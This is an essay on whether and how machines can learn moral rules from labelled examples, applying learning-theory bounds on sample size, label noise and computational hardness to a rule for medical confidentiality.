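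Finally, the pattern may be visible only to someone who already has the moral concepts. "Don't disclose if it would be a betrayal" is short, but a learner without the concept of betrayal might need an enormous rule to get the same verdicts, or find no rule at all. Better features may help such a learner more than extra cases would. The twenty features already help it a good deal, because "serious harm" and "less intrusive" involve evaluation. The target rule would be much harder to find if the form recorded only who said what, and when.

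Language models don't fit neatly here, since they learn from vast amounts of text in which people use words like "cruel" and "betrayal". Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that a form of life allows humans to learn properly from moral examples. He thinks artificial agents are unlikely to become fully competent but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality. The routine parts of medical confidentiality look like a reasonable candidate, more so than the public-interest exception, where a doctor has to weigh harms without a formula.

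Context can also hide a pattern. Väyrynen notes that an old redwood and an old bumblebee need not be similar in age, but "old" has a simple threshold once we know which kind of thing we are discussing. He suggests that "selfish" works similarly. The labels may therefore look chaotic to a learner simply because it cannot see the context.

### Networks trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, divides this into two claims: that a network can extend what it has learned to new cases, and that it can do so without general principles of any kind.

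His network processed short descriptions, one phrase at a time, in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most descriptions added motives, consequences or both, drawn from six motives and eight consequences. "Jill kills Jack to make money" was labelled impermissible. Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with many innocent lives saved, was labelled permissible. There were 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Allowing every combination of motives and consequences would give 65,536 possible cases, of which the training set covered less than 0.1%.

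Some cases imitated a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared walking away from him to ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. Guarini reports in a companion paper that the network trained on four cases of each type and then classified all 33 test cases of each type in line with that training. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every killing in its training cases had included a motive or consequence.

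So the first claim was supported in this small domain. To examine the second, Guarini looked at the network's 24 hidden units, whose values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side.

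In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and is thereby spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but by a statistical measure of distance its internal representation was closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini explains that killing counted against the act and escape from the burden counted in its favour at both stages of processing, but with different weights at each stage. The mismatch would be hard to explain if the network had treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole. He concludes that the network relies on contributory principles, which are implicit in its connections although nobody wrote them down. It is therefore a poor example of learning without principles.

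Principles seem to matter even more when someone revises a verdict. The violinist and the pregnancy form a rough contrast pair, since on one common view the main difference is between letting die and killing. Someone who sees the two cases as alike but judges them differently has to find a difference that justifies this or change one of the verdicts. Any claim that the difference does or doesn't matter is already general. The network could not take this step, because it classified cases without comparing its verdicts. Guarini proposes that a separate, more reflective process could do so using the similarities the network finds between cases. His earlier paper, *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), had also found that classification without principles might be possible but that reclassification was "more problematic".

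Guarini calls the model "crude, simplistic, toy-like", and his conclusion about Dancy is stronger than the experiment supports. He chose the verdicts that the network learned. If killing counts against an act throughout the training labels, a network that learns them will probably treat killing that way, whatever morality is like. Labels in which the same reason counts for some acts and against others might have produced a different internal structure. Finding principles in one network also doesn't show that every successful learner must have them.

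The experiment provides even less evidence about shapelessness, because its descriptions already included the moral terms "revenge", "innocent" and "imposed burden". It does show that a learner can generalize from a few dozen verdicts to new cases of the same form without being given a principle, and that a system with no written principles may still follow some. A better test of particularism would use verdicts that no experimenter had designed, and a test of shapelessness would also need descriptions without moral terms.

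## Estimating how many labelled cases are needed

In general, the number of labelled cases needed to learn a moral rule depends mainly on how many other rules the learner has to rule out. This number matters most when labelling is slow, for example if an ethics committee needs an hour to decide whether each case permits someone to disclose a confidence. Guarini's network needed only 59 cases, but they were short and he chose the verdicts himself.

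### Deriving the formula

Suppose the hypothesis class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, and one of them gets every case right. The teacher draws m cases at random and labels them correctly, and the learner returns any rule that fits all m labels. Call a rule "bad" if it misjudges more than a share ε of the cases from that source. Training can only go wrong if some bad rule happens to fit all m labels. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, work out how many cases make this unlikely. Their argument has four steps:

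1. A bad rule gets a single random case right with a probability below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, that is less than 95%.
2. The cases are independent, so the probability that this rule gets all m of them right is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. There are fewer than |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m labels is below |H| × e^(−εm).
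4. The teacher wants this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

There are 3,486,784,401 rules that consist of a single list of conditions. A rule that misjudges 5% of cases (ε = 0.05) has about a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 randomly drawn labelled cases. If all the rules were this bad, about 20 million of them would fit on average. With 532 cases, the chance that even one rule with an error rate of 5% or more fits them all is below 1%.

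The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only 14 cases at this ε. Making δ ten times smaller adds 46, but halving the error ε doubles the total.

The guarantee holds for any source of cases, as long as the cases the learner later faces come from the same source. The training cases must also be independent. If 532 consecutive cases at a general practice include several about the same family, they provide less information than 532 independent ones.

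### Two misreadings

The formula gives a sufficient number of cases, which may be far more than the learner needs. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018), call it "a lower bound for the required sample count", but the textbook they cite, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, presents it as an upper bound. Shaw and colleagues also say that far fewer cases may be enough in practice, which would be impossible if the number were a minimum. If the only candidates are "permit every disclosure" and "forbid every disclosure", for example, one labelled case shows which is correct, but the formula gives 106.

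The second slip is that Stenseke, after correctly defining δ as a failure probability, at one point calls it "generalization error", which is what ε limits. A δ of 0.01 means that a hospital group that trained 100 systems on separate random samples should expect at most about one to exceed the tolerated error rate, not that each system misjudges 1% of cases.

### The numbers for confidentiality

The table applies the formula to the twenty features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Several rows concern rules, called k-juntas, that depend on only k of the features but may combine them in any way. *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) gives an upper limit on the number of k-juntas. There are C(20,k) ways to choose k features out of twenty. The chosen features have 2ᵏ combinations of answers, and each combination can receive either verdict, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) rules for each choice of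 features.

| Rules the learner can choose from | Number of rules (at most) | Cases that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One list of conditions (a conjunction) | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | 532 |
| Any rule that uses 3 features | 291,840 | 344 |
| Any rule that uses 4 features | 317,521,920 | 484 |
| Any rule that uses 5 features | about 67 trillion | 729 |
| Any rule that uses 10 features | a number with 314 digits | 14,531 |
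| Every possible rule | a number with 315,653 digits | about 14.5 million |

The target rule uses only four features, so a learner that considers every four-feature rule needs no more than 484 cases, or about twelve weeks of full-time work for the committee. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which four features matter. The 532 cases in the first row would not guarantee success, because no single list can express the target rule.

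Irrelevant features add little to the number of cases needed. If the form had forty questions instead of twenty, the four-feature learner would need 543 cases instead of 484. Letting more features interact increases the number much more. In the last row, where the learner excludes no rules, the formula gives more than the 1,048,576 cases that exist. The committee could label every possible case with less effort, but then there would be nothing left to predict. This agrees with the no free lunch theorem, which implies that a learner must favour some rules over others to generalise.

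An error rate of 5% is also high for decisions that can kill people. With ε = 0.001, learning the conjunctions takes about 26,600 cases instead of 532. Even the short rule from the general practice, which left out danger to third parties, was wrong in only 1% of the cases there. The teacher would need about 2,420 cases to be 99% sure of avoiding every four-feature rule with an error rate of 1% or more.

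### Measuring flexibility without counting rules

The formula fails when a class has infinitely many rules. Suppose the form rated danger on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, and each candidate rule permitted disclosure when the rating was above some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the formula requires infinitely many cases. Yet the threshold is easy to learn, because each labelled case narrows the range of possible thresholds.

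The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a class of rules, even an infinite one. A class "shatters" a set of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For the threshold rules, d is 1, because a threshold can give a single case either label, but no threshold can permit disclosure in one case and forbid it in a more dangerous one.

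For the conjunctions, d is 20. We can show that it is at least 20 with twenty cases, each with "no" to a different question and "yes" to all the others. For any group of these cases, the rule that requires "yes" to exactly the questions with a "no" in that group classifies the group as wrong and the rest as permissible.

*VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) explains why rules that combine k features arbitrarily have a VC dimension of at least 2ᵏ. If we fix all the other features and run through every combination of the k features, we get 2ᵏ cases, and every possible labelling of these cases matches some rule in the class. The VC dimension can't be much larger than 2ᵏ, because shattering d cases takes at least 2ᵈ different rules. For k = 10, it lies between 1,024 and 1,041.

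### The best possible rate

For decades, the known upper and lower bounds on sample complexity differed by a logarithmic factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap. When some rule in the class labels every case correctly, the best learner needs a number of cases proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The constant of proportionality is the same for every class.

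The matching lower limit combines two older results. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, a learner needs at least the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) cases to guarantee success for every source of cases and every rule in the class. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this minimum is 88 for the conjunctions and for rules on three, four or five features, 640 for rules on ten features, and 655,360 for all possible rules. The true requirement lies between these figures and the much higher ones in the table.

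Hanneke's method trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and decides each new case by majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a much simpler and older voting method that trains each rule on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. However, a majority vote of rules may not itself be a rule in the class. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), learners that always return a rule from the class cannot in general avoid the extra logarithmic factor. A teacher who wants one short rule that an ethics committee can read may therefore need more labelled cases.

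### Why interactions are expensive

The lower limit grows with d, and d is at least 2ᵏ, so each extra feature that can interact arbitrarily with the others eventually doubles the number of cases. Suppose a learner already knows which ten features matter, and all 1,024 combinations of them are equally common. The learner can't infer the label of one combination from the labels of others, so it has to guess the labels of combinations it hasn't seen, and half its guesses will be wrong. To get its error down to 5%, it must see nine-tenths of the combinations, which takes about 2,360 random cases on average. With eleven features it takes about 4,700, and with all twenty about 2.4 million.

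Letting the learner choose which cases to ask about doesn't remove this requirement. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) states that any ordinary learner of this kind needs a number of answers that grows at least in proportion to 2ᵏ. The same is true of a learner that can ask its questions in quantum form.

This helps to show how many cases a teacher would need if moral holism were true. If every feature could change the force of every other in its own arbitrary way, the number would be impractically large. But features can interact without requiring so many cases. For example, one rule permits disclosure exactly when an odd number of the twenty answers are yes. A class with one such rule for each possible selection of the questions contains only 1,048,576 rules, and 370 cases are enough to learn any of them. So particularists and generalists could agree that a reason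 for an act in one case often counts against it in another, and still expect very different sample complexities, depending on how regular they think these changes are.

### When labels contain mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that some rule in the class fits every label. Without that assumption, even the best rule may contradict some labels, so the learner can't reject a rule because of one contradiction. It has to pick the rule with the fewest contradictions, and chance affects that count. Suppose the best rule is wrong in 20% of cases and a rival in 25%. Over 100 cases, each count typically varies by about four in either direction, so the rival could easily have fewer contradictions. As a share of the cases, this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases.

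The number of cases therefore grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² cases are enough, which for the conjunctions is about 21,800 instead of 532. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is relative to the best rule in the class. If all combinations of features are equally common, the best conjunction is wrong in 18.75% of cases, so the teacher would need 21,800 labels to guarantee an error of at most 23.75%. It would be far better to use the four-feature rules with 484 correct labels.

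Random slips increase the number of cases needed by much less. Angluin and Laird assume that some rule in the class is right, but that the teacher reports the opposite verdict with probability η, independently for each case. The correct rule then contradicts a share η of the labels, and a rule with a true error of ε contradicts a share η + ε(1 − 2η). With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, these shares are 20% and 23%, so the slips shrink the gap between the two rules from five percentage points to three.

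To detect this smaller gap, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many cases. This is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times if 20% are and 25 times if 40% are. At 50%, the labels contain no information. Angluin and Laird also report that Laird later improved the bound so that it grows with 1/ε, as it does without noise, instead of 1/ε². A careless but unbiased committee therefore has to spend more time labelling cases, but the task is still possible if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

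Deliberate tampering is much harder to tolerate than random errors. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a very wide range of hypothesis classes, no learner can guarantee success if an adversary controls a share of the training cases at least as large as ε. With ε = 0.05, corrupting one case in twenty is enough to rule out a guarantee, whereas a learner can cope with random errors in nearly half the labels.

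### Why moral disagreement is not random error

Moral mistakes tend to cluster in particular kinds of case. Suppose one case in ten at the practice concerns a patient with a stigmatised illness, and prejudice leads the labellers to wrongly permit disclosure in 60% of these cases. They mislabel 5% of the other cases at random. The correct rule then contradicts 10.5% of the labels. A rule that permits disclosure for all the stigmatised patients but is right in every other case contradicts 8.5%, so it fits the labels better, and more cases would make the learner more likely to choose it. Angluin and Laird construct a similar example, in which the wrong rule fits best although fewer than half the labels are wrong overall.

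Moral errors also depend on the person. A doctor who mistakenly believes that a patient's family always has a right to know will apply that belief to fifty more cases if asked about them. Her verdicts may be consistent, in which case checking them for contradictions will not expose the mistake.

People may disagree about a case without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose 70% of a committee would warn a patient's employer about some risk and 30% would not, and both sides have thought it through. A learner that treats this as a noise rate of 30% will learn the majority's view and count the minority's as errors. Following the majority may be a reasonable way to reach a decision, but it is a choice about whose judgment counts, and the formula for random errors can't justify that choice.

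### Learning one policy from several people

In *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, Zhang and Conitzer (2019) try to account for who gave each label. In their model, there is one correct rule, and each person has a distorted version of it. Each person uses their version to judge random cases, and the learner tries to recover the correct rule from everyone's verdicts. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether moral questions have a correct rule, and suggest that such a rule may be just a useful fiction.

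In the first example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each judge three cases described by three features. Each person's verdicts fit a simple conjunction, but no conjunction fits all nine verdicts. If the learner picks the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest verdicts, it has one best choice, which conflicts with two. If it first takes a majority vote on each distinct case and then looks for the best fit, four conjunctions tie. So the rule learned from the group depends partly on how the learner combines the verdicts.

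Zhang and Conitzer prove that choosing the rule with the fewest conflicts works if people's distorted versions are on average closer to the correct rule than to any other rule in the class. The number of judgments needed grows with ln|H| and with 1/α², where α measures how much closer they are. With enough people, one judgment from each is sufficient. They also analyse a method, not used in the example, that learns each person's rule separately and then combines the learned rules by vote on every possible case. This method works if each person is more likely than not to be right about each case.

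Fewer judgments are needed when the form of the rules is known. In one model, each of n features counts equally, either for or against, and the verdict follows the side with more features. For each feature, a person has the right direction with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks one at random. The number of people needed then grows with ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)², and the total number of judgments grows with n times that amount. The guarantee for the general method, which chooses the rule with the fewest conflicts, requires roughly n times as many judgments.

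They also prove that the number of people needed cannot grow more slowly than this, even if the learner knows each person's rule exactly. Having each person judge more cases therefore cannot make up for having too few people. Suppose there are twenty features and η is 0.5, so each person has a 75% chance of being right about any given feature. If the learner knew everyone's rule exactly, a standard estimate shows that 61 people would be enough for the majority to be right about all twenty features with 99% probability.

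However, these guarantees depend on people's distortions cancelling out. If most doctors share a prejudice, or trained under the same mistaken guideline, their average view can be closer to a wrong rule than to the right one, and recruiting more such doctors will reinforce the error. A teacher should probably recruit labellers whose mistakes are likely to differ, such as patients, nurses and lawyers, although they may disagree about what the rule should be.

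### Why large neural networks need fewer cases

One objection is that these bounds seem irrelevant to the systems people now use. A language model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a rough bound for any learner that stores each parameter in 64 bits. For a model with 7 billion parameters, and the same ε and δ as before, the bound is about 360 trillion labelled cases. Yet developers often get useful results by fine-tuning such models on a few thousand examples.

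Loose arithmetic explains only part of the gap. Standard image-recognition networks can memorise a large training set of randomly labelled pictures, so their hypothesis class is flexible enough to fit almost anything. When the same network trains on the true labels, it does well on new pictures. The hypothesis class and the number of cases are the same in both experiments, so they can't explain why the network generalises only when it trains on the true labels.

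One explanation is that training favours some rules over others. Many parameter settings fit the training cases, but training usually starts from small random values and changes them gradually, which tends to produce relatively simple rules. Shaw and colleagues mention a related suggestion, that networks implicitly restrict themselves to "naturally occurring" functions, but consider it far too vague to guarantee anything about moral behaviour. Their criticism still applies, because a rule that is simple for a network may not seem simple to an ethics committee.

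With a refinement to the formula, such a preference can replace a small class. Before seeing any labels, the teacher gives each rule a binary code, with shorter codes for more plausible rules and no code forming the beginning of another. In step 3 of the derivation, rules with shorter codes then receive a larger share of δ, so the length of the learned rule's code times ln 2 replaces ln|H|. The target rule fits into 40 bits: 11 to indicate how many features it uses, 13 to pick out its four features, and 16 to give the verdicts on all combinations of them. If the learner finds a 40-bit rule that fits 647 random cases, the usual guarantee holds, even though the class contains every possible rule. Without the preference, the bound was 14.5 million cases. If the labels were random, a short rule would almost certainly not fit them, and there would be no useful guarantee.

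Making a network larger can also reduce its error on new cases. As networks grow, this error often rises until they are just large enough to fit every training label, then falls again as they grow further, a pattern called double descent. A likely reason is that a larger network has more ways to fit the same labels, including smoother ones in which a mislabelled case affects only very similar cases. That would help with isolated labelling mistakes but not with a prejudice that affects a whole category of patients.

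For language models, pretraining may matter most. A model that has read millions of stories about secrets and betrayals doesn't need to learn those concepts from the labelled cases. It may only need the cases to identify which of its existing distinctions the teacher means. Fine-tuning can also achieve a lot by adjusting a small number of values. If it adjusted only 100 numbers, chosen in advance and stored in 16 bits each, the bound for noisy labels would fall from 360 trillion to about 890,000. This is still far more than developers use, so the small number of adjusted values explains only part of the gap. These explanations are compatible, but no theory yet predicts how many labelled cases a given model will need to learn a given moral rule.

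### What survives of the bounds

The lower limits apply to networks of any size. If the correct verdicts depended on arbitrary interactions among many features, no network could learn them from a few hundred cases, whatever its design or training method. When a network succeeds with so few, the rule must have had some structure that suited the network's bias or that the network had already learned in pretraining, so the success is weak evidence that it will do as well with a different moral rule.

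The learner's preference for some rules over others must also be set before it sees the labelled cases. A preference from pretraining meets this condition only if the pretraining text didn't contain those cases and their verdicts. If it did, the model may have memorized the verdicts, and fitting them is no evidence that it can judge new cases.

The formula is most useful for large networks after training has finished, because there is then only one rule to assess, so ln|H| is zero and the number of parameters no longer matters. If the model's error rate were above 5%, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 93 fresh random cases right in a row. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take 4,606 correct answers in a row.

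## Estimating how much computation training needs

A sample of labelled cases can contain enough information to identify a good rule even when there is no quick way to find it. The learner still has to search its hypothesis class, which can take far longer than labelling the cases did.

### Five features out of a thousand

Suppose a hospital replaces the twenty-question form with its full electronic record, which has 1,000 yes/no features. Whether staff may disclose a confidence depends on five of these features, but nobody knows which five or how they combine. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the PAC formula gives 1,131 cases, or about 28 weeks of full-time work for the ethics committee.

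The simplest way to find the rule is to try every set of five features. For each set, the learner sorts the cases into 32 groups by those five features and rejects the set if any group contains both verdicts. There are about 8.25 trillion sets, so a computer that checked a million per second would need about three months. If the verdict depended on ten features, 15,367 cases would be enough, about 14 times as many. But there would be about 32 billion times as many sets to try, and the same computer would need eight billion years.

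The twenty-question form has only 15,504 sets of five questions, which a computer can check almost instantly. Irrelevant features add few cases to the sample the learner needs but can make the search far longer. Whether the learner can avoid this search depends on how the relevant features combine.

### Rules with ordered exceptions

Many moral rules have the form "wrong, unless …, unless …". Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, showed that a learner can find such rules quickly. A *decision list* is a series of conditions, each with a verdict, and the first condition that applies settles the case. As a decision list, the target rule for confidences looks like this:

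1. If the person explicitly consented, disclosure is permissible.
2. Otherwise, if the law requires disclosure, it is permissible.
3. Otherwise, if a less intrusive remedy exists, it is wrong.
4. Otherwise, if silence exposes a third party to serious harm, it is permissible.
5. Otherwise, it is wrong.

Rivest's method builds a list from the top. It finds a condition for which all matching cases have the same verdict, makes that condition the next line, sets those cases aside and repeats. It never has to undo a choice, because a list that fits all the cases also fits those that remain. With twenty features and one feature per line, 1,508 cases are enough, and the method needs fewer than three million checks.

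A verdict that keeps reversing as new facts come in may still take little computation to learn. For example, a three-line list is enough to say that breaking a promise is wrong, that it is permissible if it saves a life, and that it is wrong if it saves a life but leads to many more deaths.

The method finds a list that fits, but not necessarily a short one. Finding the shortest such list is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always did it quickly could be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

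Allowing long lists also increases the number of cases. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about 146,000 cases for lists of any length with one feature per line, which would take the committee 70 years to label. If the teacher knows that only five features matter, it would be better to label 1,131 cases and spend three months trying every set of five.

Rivest's method also assumes correct labels. A single mislabelled case can make it reject a correct line, and Rivest left learning from noisy labels as an open problem.

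### Verdicts that flip with every consideration

The rule that permits disclosure exactly when an odd number of answers are yes is a *parity* rule, in which changing any one of the k relevant features flips the verdict. Here k might be five. Realistic moral examples are hard to find, but one is a patient who keeps changing her mind about consent. Her original answer stands only if she has reversed it an even number of times.

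Suppose the correct verdict depends on the parity of five features, all combinations of features are equally common, and a learner has found four of the five. The parity of those four matches the correct verdict only half the time, because the missing feature flips the verdict in half the cases. A learner that improves by small steps therefore gets no sign that it is close.

With perfect labels, Gaussian elimination is a shortcut for working out which features matter. Each case gives an equation for whether the number of relevant features present is odd or even. Adding two equations cancels the features that their cases share, and Gaussian elimination does this systematically. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), the number of steps grows with the number of cases times the square of the number of features. For 1,131 cases and 1,000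 features, that is about 1.1 billion steps, which takes a computer seconds. If all combinations of features are equally common, those cases will almost certainly leave only one possible answer.

Wrong labels make this method fail because errors accumulate as the learner adds equations together. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the sum of ten equations is right about 67% of the time, and the sum of a hundred is right about 50.001% of the time, barely better than chance. In principle, the noise only modestly increases the number of cases needed, but the learner can no longer use this fast method to learn from them.

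### What is proved about parity and what is conjectured

Theorists have proved that parity is hard for *statistical query* learners, which use only averages over many cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why. If each average is measured to within a tolerance τ, at most about 1/τ² possible parity rules can noticeably affect it. With τ = 0.01 that is 10,000 rules, so covering all 8.25 trillion sets of five features would take about 825 million averages. If any number of features may matter, the learner needs either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones.

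Noisy parity is only conjectured to be hard for learners that can use individual cases. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, report that it is commonly believed that the number of steps needed to find k relevant features among n grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k, even with very little noise. Some encryption schemes depend on this problem being hard. A faster method is known for parity rules that may use any number of features, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

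Recent work has strengthened the case for the conjecture without proving it. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, show that a method that solves even a small fraction of noisy parity problems could be turned into one that solves almost all problems of a smaller, less noisy kind. So if the smaller problems are hard, the larger ones are hard in nearly all cases.

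Theorists don't yet know where the boundary lies. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a related problem in which each case involves only a few features. Twice as many cases as features are enough to tell real labels from random ones, but nobody knows exactly when a fast method can do so. One standard heuristic predicts the problem is hard in situations where simple algorithms succeed.

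### How long neural networks take

Neural networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network that reduce its error on a few cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parity rules in which k of n features were relevant, with k between two and four and n at most thirty. Every kind could learn the rules with suitable settings, though not in every run. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

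The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The networks were not searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and no network did in a million runs. While the error stayed flat, other measurements showed the relevant features gradually gaining influence. A teacher who watches only the error rate could therefore stop training just before it succeeds, or continue indefinitely with a network that will never learn the rule.

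Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of gradient descent can learn these rules from about n^(k − 1) cases, which roughly matches the lower limit for statistical query learners. For five features out of 1,000, that is on the order of a trillion cases, although 1,131 cases contain enough information to learn the rule.

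That limit may not apply to ordinary gradient descent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between the two "tenuous", because the limit assumes a kind of noise that ordinary training doesn't have. Earlier researchers had even built an artificial network that learns parities by gradient descent. Barzilai and Shamir prove a limit for ordinary gradient descent on a continuous function related to parity. The useful signal in each adjustment is so weak that the network's settings change almost at random, and a standard two-layer network cannot learn the function from any number of cases that is polynomial in the number of features.

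### Hardness results for whole classes of rules

Stenseke surveys results about broader classes of rules. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant studied rules made of two lists of conditions joined by "or". They proved that no learner can always find a good rule of this form quickly unless R = NP, meaning that randomised methods can quickly solve every problem in NP.

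The proof amounts to turning a seating problem into a learning problem. A host wants to divide guests between two tables so that no group of friends ends up entirely at one table. Each guest becomes a feature. For each guest there is a permissible case in which only that guest's feature is "no", and for each group there is a wrong case in which only its members' features are "no". If a suitable seating plan exists, a two-list rule fits these cases. It has one list for each table, and each list requires a "yes" for everyone at the other table. If no plan exists, no two-list rule fits. A learner that always found such rules quickly would therefore solve the seating problem, which is among the hardest in NP.

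The same result holds for three lists, the form of the target rule for confidences. But that rule is easy to learn in other forms, as the table shows for twenty features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Form of the learner's answer | Cases that are enough | Fast method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three lists of conditions joined by "or" | 1,411 | None in general, unless R = NP |
| Several requirements, each met by any one of up to three answers | 137,613 | Start with all 9,920 possible requirements and delete any that a permissible case fails to meet |
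| Decision list with one feature per line | 1,508 | Rivest's method |

In the second form, the target rule has two conditions, and both must be met. The first is consent, a legal requirement or danger to a third party. The second is consent, a legal requirement or no gentler remedy. Every rule with three lists can be written in this form, so a learner allowed to answer in it avoids Pitt and Valiant's obstacle, although the formula then gives almost a hundred times as many cases. Rivest points out that enlarging the set of possible answers can make learning easier, because a good answer may be easier to find.

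Some rules are hard to learn even when the learner can give its answer in any form. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits the first results of this kind to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who relied on cryptographic assumptions. Suppose each case is an encrypted message and its label is one bit of the original message. Anyone with the public key can make as many labelled cases as they like, so a learner that could predict new labels would break the encryption.

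For a long time, nobody could prove this kind of hardness from NP-hardness instead of cryptographic assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) does so by limiting the number of cases the learner sees. Each rule encodes a logic puzzle and its solution. One useful case reveals the puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and work out all the other labels. A learner with many cases can read the solution from their labels without solving the puzzle. Under a strong but standard assumption, a constant-factor increase in the number of cases reduces the time needed to learn the rule from exponential to linear.

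### Does this apply to the moral rules people hold?

These results rule out a fast learner that succeeds with every rule in a class and every source of cases. They don't show that any particular rule is hard to learn, since, as Pitt and Valiant note, a program could have that rule built in. They also say that their proofs cover only particular sources of cases and that learning may be feasible for more natural ones. For example, a hospital's case files don't normally encode seating problems, and nobody's view of confidentiality involves decrypting messages.

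People learn moral rules with limited time and experience, which suggests that many of them have a structure that suits human learners. This evidence is weak, though, because people learn from explanations as well as verdicts and may learn only an approximation. The same rule may also be much harder to learn for a machine with different biases.

### Putting easier cases first

Changing the order or mix of cases can reveal structure that is hard to detect in the final mix. For example, under a parity rule with five relevant features, disclosure is permissible if an odd number of them are present. If every feature is equally likely to be present or absent, knowing one relevant feature doesn't help the learner predict the verdict. But if the teacher starts with simpler cases, in which each feature is present only 10% of the time, disclosure is permissible in about 30% of the cases without a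 given relevant feature and about 70% of the cases with it. An irrelevant feature makes no difference, so the learner can find the relevant ones by checking each feature separately.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) proves that a network trained on a suitable sequence of cases can learn parity with an amount of computation that grows only polynomially with the number of features, with an exponent that doesn't increase with k. It also describes another class of rules that a network cannot learn from some such sequences. A later paper, *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023), notes that the earlier proof requires unusually large adjustments during training.

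The order of examples can also help a learner follow chains of steps. A patient might authorise her daughter to decide, the daughter might authorise a lawyer, and so on, and the learner has to work out who finally decides. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies an abstract version of this task. A statistical query learner with limited computing time that sees only the final answers needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the number grows only polynomially if it learns chains of one step first, then two, then four and so on.

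*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a stronger result for processes in which the learner can train on individual steps. The number of cases and queries its algorithm needs grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps.

These benefits may not carry over to pretrained language models. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training with random order on artificial deduction problems, using several model families and two training methods. Easy-to-hard training had no consistent advantage for the same amount of training. Pretrained models may already be able to do the simple steps, whereas the theorems concern networks that start without them.

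### Labelling the steps

A teacher can also label intermediate results. Suppose the committee records a running verdict after each of the five relevant considerations. The learner first looks for the feature that matches the first record, then for the feature that turns the first record into the second, and so on. This takes at most 5,000 tries instead of 8.25 trillion. The method still works if 5% of the records are wrong, because the right feature fits about 90% of the time and the wrong ones fit about half the time.

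Even one intermediate label can help a lot. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the example of a parity rule with three relevant features. Revealing one leaves two to find, and under the usual scaling, each feature removed divides the number of cases by roughly the total number of features.

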